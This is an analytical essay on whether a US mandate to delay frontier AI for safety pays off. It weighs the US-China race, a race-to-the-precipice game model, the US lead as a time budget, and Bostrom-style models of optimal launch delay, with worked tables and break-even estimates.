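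Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under a US export licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". The Commerce Department has also tightened the rules on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power they couldn't buy.

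If Bessent is right about the chips, China could find it harder to keep up as models need more computing power. A US developer under a mandate would also have more chips to help it recover lost time. But Bessent is defending his own government's policy, and weak demand for the H200 could mean that Chinese companies expect to manage without it. A large lead in chips has so far produced a lead of only several months in models, partly because developers who are behind can train their models on the leading models' answers.

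### Is China pursuing the same goal?

The race argument is mostly about superintelligence. Chinese and American developers could build similar models even if their governments have different aims, and it is much less clear that China's leaders are trying to build superintelligence first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that claims of a Chinese dash for superintelligence go well beyond the evidence. China's official plans focus more on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, for example, set targets for how widely people and companies should use AI by 2027 and 2030.

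Some Chinese companies do have the more ambitious goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims to build AI that matches people in all areas, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. The government could adopt that goal too if it believed the United States was about to succeed.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had already warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it discourages cooperation and may persuade the other side to start racing. In a real race, developers might also neglect safety and governments might come into conflict. Even a clear victory could give one group too much power.

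The "missile gap" is a case of a country misjudging its rival. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, yet it went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force.

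The comparison with the missile gap has limits. That mistake was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and it lasted because outsiders couldn't count them. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so the evidence that China is close is much stronger. A mistake about AI would more likely be about what China's government intends to do, which nobody can learn by testing a model.

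People can also reject the language of a race without ignoring the competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar complaint about Amodei's June essay, in which he described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies.

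The question of superintelligence may matter less for a mandate than it seems, because a rival that wanted only better hacking tools could still take advantage of a US delay.

### Would China keep going if the United States slowed down?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. According to a Chinese state report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in November that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But a leader can want AI under control and still prefer that the other country be the one to slow down.

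A rival does not always match a country's restraint. President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. AI developers need large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory, but inspectors would still have to work out what the computers inside were doing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) explains why rivals find it hard to slow down. In its model, each team has a skill level and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

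A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

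s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the follower still holds back. That level is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If taking every precaution would delay a team by a year, a six-month lead gives a Δ of 0.5. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead |
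|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, a longer lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions and still stay ahead. Less hostility also makes the race safer. The model therefore offers support both to people who want to protect the American lead and to people who object to race rhetoric.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding more teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that it could win by being slightly less careful about safety.

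The same algebra can show what would happen if a law forced only the leader to take every precaution, although the paper does not deal with mandates. With enmity at 1, the follower would always overtake the leader. If the leader had been four months ahead, the follower could overtake while keeping two-thirds of full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 33 percent. If the leader had been eight months ahead, the follower would have to give up much more safety to overtake, and the chance of disaster would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

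So a mandate that makes a country lose its lead could still make the world safer, at least if the lead was short. A government that considered a rival's victory as bad as a disaster would still oppose the mandate. People disagree about slowing down partly because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be, and better safety research can't settle that question.

The model simplifies the race heavily by assuming that each team makes a single choice about safety, there is one winner, and nobody copies or steals anything. Gan notes that two recent papers, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also treat the rival as a player that makes its own decisions. Gan's model instead treats the lead as a fixed deadline, so a mandate can't change how fast the rival moves.

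### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

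McGuire thinks the relationship may not allow much more than these results. Even the incident channel needs further work, according to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to agree which were serious enough to share.

Testing before release is the topic closest to an assurance mandate. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Gilad Abiri went further in Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

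According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, and neither government has explained how it would check compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most, while a binding international agreement could allow a delay of years and potentially decades. Its plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040*, would have both countries open up their AI research so that each could see what the other was doing (Lawfare).

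Under such an agreement, companies would keep acquiring chips that they couldn't use to build better models. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of those chips at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had slowed down. The group therefore suggests that each side should be able to destroy the other's computing power, which would give both a reason to keep the agreement.

### Does a lead in models become lasting power?

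A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI starts to speed up its own development, because the same lead in time would then mean a larger gap in ability. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the leader finishes at month 18. By his equations, a rival following the same path six months later would be 0.10 behind on a 0-to-1 scale of ability when the leader is six months in, and 0.71 behind when the leader finishes.

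In that scenario, though, the rival reaches the same level six months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use those months to do something the rival couldn't undo. It might disable the rival's data centres or weapons, or use AI to grow so much faster that the gap kept widening. The first would be an act of war, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. People who think the lead would be decisive rarely explain which of these they expect.

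The history of the atomic bomb suggests that even a long lead can fade. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That four-year lead did not give the United States lasting control over its rival. But the comparison may understate how much a lead in AI would be worth, because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a bomb, might design a better version of itself.

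A lead in models also adds little economic power if companies are slow to use them. Most US firms still don't report using AI, so a country with slightly older models could gain more by adopting them widely. The stock of chips may matter more, since it limits how many people and companies can use a model at once.

Theft could shorten a lead further. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign government. If the United States raced to build a superhuman system, China might steal it soon afterwards. The group thinks slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when such systems arrive.

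### The lead as a budget

A country can use the time its lead gives it to work on safety. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American methods. Both figures are the group's judgements, and nobody can test the second without an actual halt.

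Together, they imply that China would cover four to eight months of normal American progress in twelve months, so it would move at one-third to two-thirds of the usual American pace. If the lead is G months, a halt of D months would leave a lead of

G × (1 − D/12).

| Length of halt | Lead left, starting from 4 months | From 6 months | From 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.3 months | 5 months | 6.7 months |
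| 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | None | None | None |
| 18 months | China ahead | China ahead | China ahead |

The formula assumes that China would advance at a steady pace throughout the halt. If China moved faster at first, while it still had better American models to copy, a short halt would shrink the lead by more than the amount in the table.

Slowing down shrinks a lead by much the same amount as stopping, if both cause the same delay. Suppose the United States' lead stays constant when it works at full speed, and shrinks twice as fast when it stops as when it works at half speed. Two years at half speed would then reduce the lead as much as a one-year halt, because both put American development a year behind schedule.

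A 60-day review that applied only to release would not shorten the American lead if the developer could keep training its next model. A Chinese company might have the best model on the market for a while, but American researchers would be as far ahead as before. If training also had to stop, each review would shorten the lead by a sixth of its current length. Six reviews would eliminate it unless American developers regained ground between reviews, which their larger supply of chips might help them do.

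An open-ended gate on training could easily exceed the budget. The 12-month delay in Gan's main simulation would use up the whole lead, and the 25-month delay that results when safety productivity is half the assumed level would probably put China ahead.

If the delay stays within the budget, the United States can return to full speed while it is still ahead. It might also recover from a longer delay, because China, once ahead, would have no better American model to copy, and American developers would still have more chips. But nobody knows how long catching up would take, and China might do something irreversible with its lead before then.

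The timing of a delay also matters. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. They expect extra time to be most useful after that, because the risk will be higher and AI will be able to help with safety research. They disagree about whether a sharp slowdown today would do much good, though all of them favour trying out a moderate one. A mandate that caused long delays now could use up part of the country's lead, leaving less time for later models that may be much more dangerous.

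Legislators could protect the lead by linking the rule to China's progress. The group suggests that the government first limit risk to a level the United States could achieve alone, then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules or relax it if China sped up.

This would limit how much of its lead the US could lose under a mandate, but it would mean accepting more danger. If China were catching up just as the models were becoming hard to control, the government would have to relax the limit when developers most needed it. Developers who wanted looser rules would also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress. US officials can check those claims by testing the models that Chinese companies release, but they may know very little about unreleased ones.

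## When does the safety gained outweigh the delay?

Delaying a dangerous AI system gives researchers time to make it safer, but people face other dangers while they wait. Under a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, it is worth waiting as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than it adds from those other dangers.

Let b be the yearly chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster wipes out humanity before the AI is launched. Let x be the chance that launching the AI does so. Assume that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If the launch happens after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

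e^(−bt) × (1 − x).

If safety research lowers x at a rate of r a year, waiting improves this chance as long as

x > b/(b + r).

Suppose the other dangers total 0.1 percent a year and research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. People should then wait until the launch risk has fallen to 0.9 percent, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20 percent. But if research doesn't reduce the launch risk, r is zero, and under the rule they should launch immediately, however dangerous the system is, because the other dangers would eventually kill everyone.

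The rule is based only on whether humanity survives. It gives no weight to the people who would die of cancer or old age during those 29 years.

### Bostrom's choice of launch date

Bostrom counts only people alive today. For them, the main harm of waiting is that they may die before the launch. His 97 percent threshold, described earlier, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching, using life expectancies of 1,400 and 40 years respectively. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent.

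He then lets people choose the date. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch and n the rate after a successful one. Bostrom gives the life expectancy from launching after t years as

(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − x)/n.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by their life expectancy afterwards. If x falls at a rate of r, the best time to launch is when it reaches

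(m − n)/(m + r).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and n at 1/1,400. If research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the risk falls to 19 percent. That takes 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is only 1.7 years if research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, because most of the risk is soon removed. If research cuts it by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves little.

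The next table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns before it. In every column, research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Starting risk | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | If life is also twice as good after launch | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
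| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years, while the life people would have without superintelligence is worth 18. The 97 percent threshold then falls to 44 percent. Anyone who quotes the 97 percent figure is assuming that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year.

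Risk aversion also favours waiting. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this by valuing each extra year of life a little less than the one before. The effect is fairly small, partly because the discount rate already reduces the value of a very long life.

### How many people die while they wait?

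Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 40 overstates the harm of short delays. He chose it to match the 40-year life expectancy he assumes, but a constant rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Most people die when they are old, so the actual near-term rate is much lower, at about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population.

The best time to launch depends on the death rate at that time, so the present rate is the right one for judging a short delay. The table shows how far the launch risk should fall before people stop waiting.

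| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch at, with 2.5% dying each year | Launch at, with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Correcting the death rate can reverse the model's result on whether to wait. Suppose the launch risk is 10 percent and a year's research would lower it to 9 percent. Launching now gives people a life expectancy of 1,260 years. Waiting a year lowers this to about 1,243 years at Bostrom's death rate but raises it to about 1,265 at the actual rate.

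An annual death rate of 0.75 percent is too low for long delays, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research that cuts it by 10 percent a year, the corrected delay is at most 11 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's table.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the same formula, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, since those members are more likely to be old, ill or poor.

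### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers build a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He assumes risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for the five years after that.

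Under these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk almost in half, and the next five cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. The best pause is therefore often 1.3 years or less. The table gives Bostrom's results if the system is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause once the system exists |
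|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |

He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, people who could also choose how quickly to build the system would often do best to build it quickly. With a risk of 20 percent today, they would skip the five years of development if they could, then pause for 1.3 years before release.

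This would favour a gate on release over a gate on training. But Bostrom's model assumes that all the danger of catastrophe comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while researchers study it. That assumption may be wrong, because internal OpenAI models reached the internet this year, and a foreign government could steal a system during the pause. If the danger begins in the laboratory, finishing the system sooner leaves less time to prepare for it.

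The burst of progress is also a guess. If it never came, a pause at the end would achieve no more than a pause at any other time.

### Objections to the 97 percent threshold

Some readers of Bostrom's paper replied that researchers could extend people's lives with narrower AI systems or ordinary medicine and build safer superintelligence later, so the choice is not between superintelligence and certain death. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would make longer delays worthwhile. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. But he treats such a breakthrough as a possible complication and never estimates its likelihood.

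The threshold also leaves out outcomes other than long life and extinction. One reader worried that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. If so, people could accept an even higher chance of building one.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people don't value their lives this way. He expects that most would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about future generations, whom the model leaves out. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

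Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he was working out what follows from one moral view and would not endorse that view as a complete guide. Häggström had anticipated this defence and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. The demand for consent is hard to dismiss, because a failed launch would kill people who had refused the risk. But a delay also harms people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would rather take the risk.

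Another reader objects that, by the paper's own arithmetic, the simple model can favour a launch that almost everyone would call mass murder. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of people who die. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. The model would favour the launch because 42 is more than 40.

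The reader adds that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone should be even less acceptable than the first deal to anyone who cares about the future, because the 3 percent who survive that deal could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not. The acceptable risk is lower in his later models, but they still add up expected years of life in much the same way, so the objection still applies.

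### Counting future generations

People who give weight to future generations can justify much longer delays. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Each year of delay loses a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which is worth a delay of up to ten million years. On this view, the deaths and lost income from a delay of a few decades hardly matter compared with even a tiny improvement in safety.

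In practice, other dangers would limit the delay, because humanity would almost certainly not survive ten million years with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Binder's rule accounts for these dangers, which is why it gives 29 years in the earlier example. The next table compares that result with the two versions of Bostrom's basic model, assuming a starting risk of 20 percent and research that cuts that risk by a tenth each year.

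| What people want to protect | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 0.75% of people die | 6% | Up to 11 years |
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people die | 19% | 8 months |

A person can want a longer delay without valuing future generations as much as people alive today. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With the same starting risk and rate of research, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and by the model's formula the risk at launch fell from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

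Whether a legislator should count future people is a moral question, and public policy is inconsistent on it. A critic of the paper pointed to climate rules and nuclear waste plans that protect people who don't exist yet. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Both are right about what governments do, but someone can care more about present citizens and still think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss.

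### What are growth and safety worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) describes the question the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied in his 2024 work: if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, how much risk would be worth taking? The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones found that people could reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also lowered death rates.

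Longer life makes such a difference because a year of life is already worth much more than extra consumption can add to it. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life. Suppose, as Jones does in the 2025 paper, that consuming c times as much adds 1 − 1/c to the value of a year. Doubling consumption then raises that value from 4.5 to 5, and even unlimited wealth raises it only to 5.5.

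Someone with these preferences would never accept more than an 18 percent risk of death for money alone, because 1 − 4.5/5.5 is 0.18. If extra money lost value more slowly, there might be no such limit. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so a technology that greatly extended life could justify a much larger risk.

Jones (2025) examines how much to spend on making AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this valuation could justify spending about 5 percent of national output on safety every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the COVID pandemic to address a mortality risk of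 about 0.3 percent.

His full model puts optimal spending higher, at 15.8 percent of output each year, for a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. This looks too high even using the paper's own dollar values. Ten years of that spending would cost about $134,000 per person, while removing half of a 1 percent risk is worth only $50,000. The model's other results, including the finding that at least 1 percent of output is justified in most cases, may be too high for the same reason.

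Spending on that scale could make sense if the risk were higher. At 5 percent, the lowest of the survey medians given earlier, halving the risk would be worth $250,000 per person.

The $100,000 figure can also be used to compare safety with lost output. For about 340 million Americans, lowering the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. In the earlier example where AI adds half a point to growth, a one-year delay costs about $1.5 trillion if the economy catches up and $30 trillion if it never does. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 points in the second. If AI's extra growth were so large and lasting that the loss had no limit, there would be no break-even point under this method.

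Agencies derive the value of a life mainly from how much people pay to avoid small risks, so that value may not apply well to the death of everyone. It also leaves out lives in other countries, which a safer launch would protect too.

### The value of waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the AI safer, as long as people learn more about the danger. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty is a reason to put off an irreversible choice, such as building on wild land. People who wait can still build later, but once they build, nothing they learn can save the land. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Lensman that applies similar reasoning to transformative technologies and finds that delaying adoption can be best when the harm would be irreversible.

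Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −200, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Waiting a year reduces the value of success to 98 but gives researchers time to test the system, and nobody launches it if it fails the test.

| Share of dangerous systems the tests catch | Expected value of waiting a year |
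|---|---|
| All | 78.4 |
| Half | 58.4 |
| None | 38.4 |

In this example, tests that caught only 4 percent of dangerous systems would justify the year's delay. False alarms reduce the benefit, but if the tests caught every dangerous system, waiting would still be better than launching now, even if they permanently blocked nearly half of all safe ones.

Bostrom adds tests to his model. The true risk starts at one of seven levels, from 1 to 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Each time research lowers the risk by another fifth, researchers test the system, and it fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. People then decide whether to launch or keep working.

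Tests can shorten the delay as well as lengthen it. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, they cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people could launch sooner when the results were good. In another, they doubled the wait to about 3 years but lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. People did better with tests in all eight scenarios, though the gain was never more than 4 percent.

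A rule that allows release only once a system meets safety standards has an advantage over a pause of fixed length, because the delay can be shorter or longer depending on the evidence. Bostrom agrees that such a rule might be better in theory than a ban, but he warns that regulators could find it hard to define sensible standards precisely enough. Tests are also useless if officials have already decided what to do.

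The case for waiting fails if nobody learns anything from the delay. In the table, people who wait a year without learning anything end up with 38.4 instead of 40, and they also face another year of other dangers. If researchers can learn about a future system's dangers only by studying something close to it, they may learn little from a pause several years before it is built. A mandate that only made developers fill in forms for a year would have the same problem.

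Deaths during the delay are irreversible too, but a government that finds it has waited too long can still launch the system for the people still alive.

### A break-even for people alive today

The simplest way to compare a delay with the safety it provides is to count lives on both sides. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A delay breaks even if

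cut in risk = lives lost to the delay ÷ 8.2 billion.

Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, a one-year delay leads to about 1.6 million deaths. To offset those deaths, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by 0.019 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,300.

The last column below shows how high the initial risk must be for the safety gained from a year's research to outweigh the delay, if that research cuts the risk by a tenth.

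| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Pass-through | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in risk needed | Starting risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.6 million | 0.019 points | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1 | 6.2 million | 0.076 points | 0.76% |
| 50% | 1 | 31 million | 0.38 points | 3.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 62 million | 0.76 points | 7.6% |

Even if AI would prevent every death and a delay postponed all its benefits, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. The actual threshold is slightly lower, because AI can prevent deaths only if the launch succeeds.

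Counting years of life lost instead of lives lost could favour the delay further. The average person killed by a catastrophe would lose about 40 years, while many of those who died during a delay would be old and so would lose fewer years. This difference disappears if AI would have given everyone the same very long life.

The calculation covers only deaths. Including lost income and a lost strategic lead would raise the break-even, as would displacement. In the earlier example where 30 percent of the work moves to developers who run twice the risk, only 40 percent of the safety gain remains, so the delay would have to remove 0.047 points of risk from the regulated developers' work to cut risk by 0.019 points overall.

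The break-even also applies to only one year of delay, and later years may be harder to justify. If the risk starts at 5 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year removes 0.5 percentage points and the tenth removes about 0.19. Under the assumptions in the third row of the table, further delay would stop being worthwhile after three years. Under those in the first row, it would remain worthwhile for about three decades if research kept up the same pace, which is not guaranteed.
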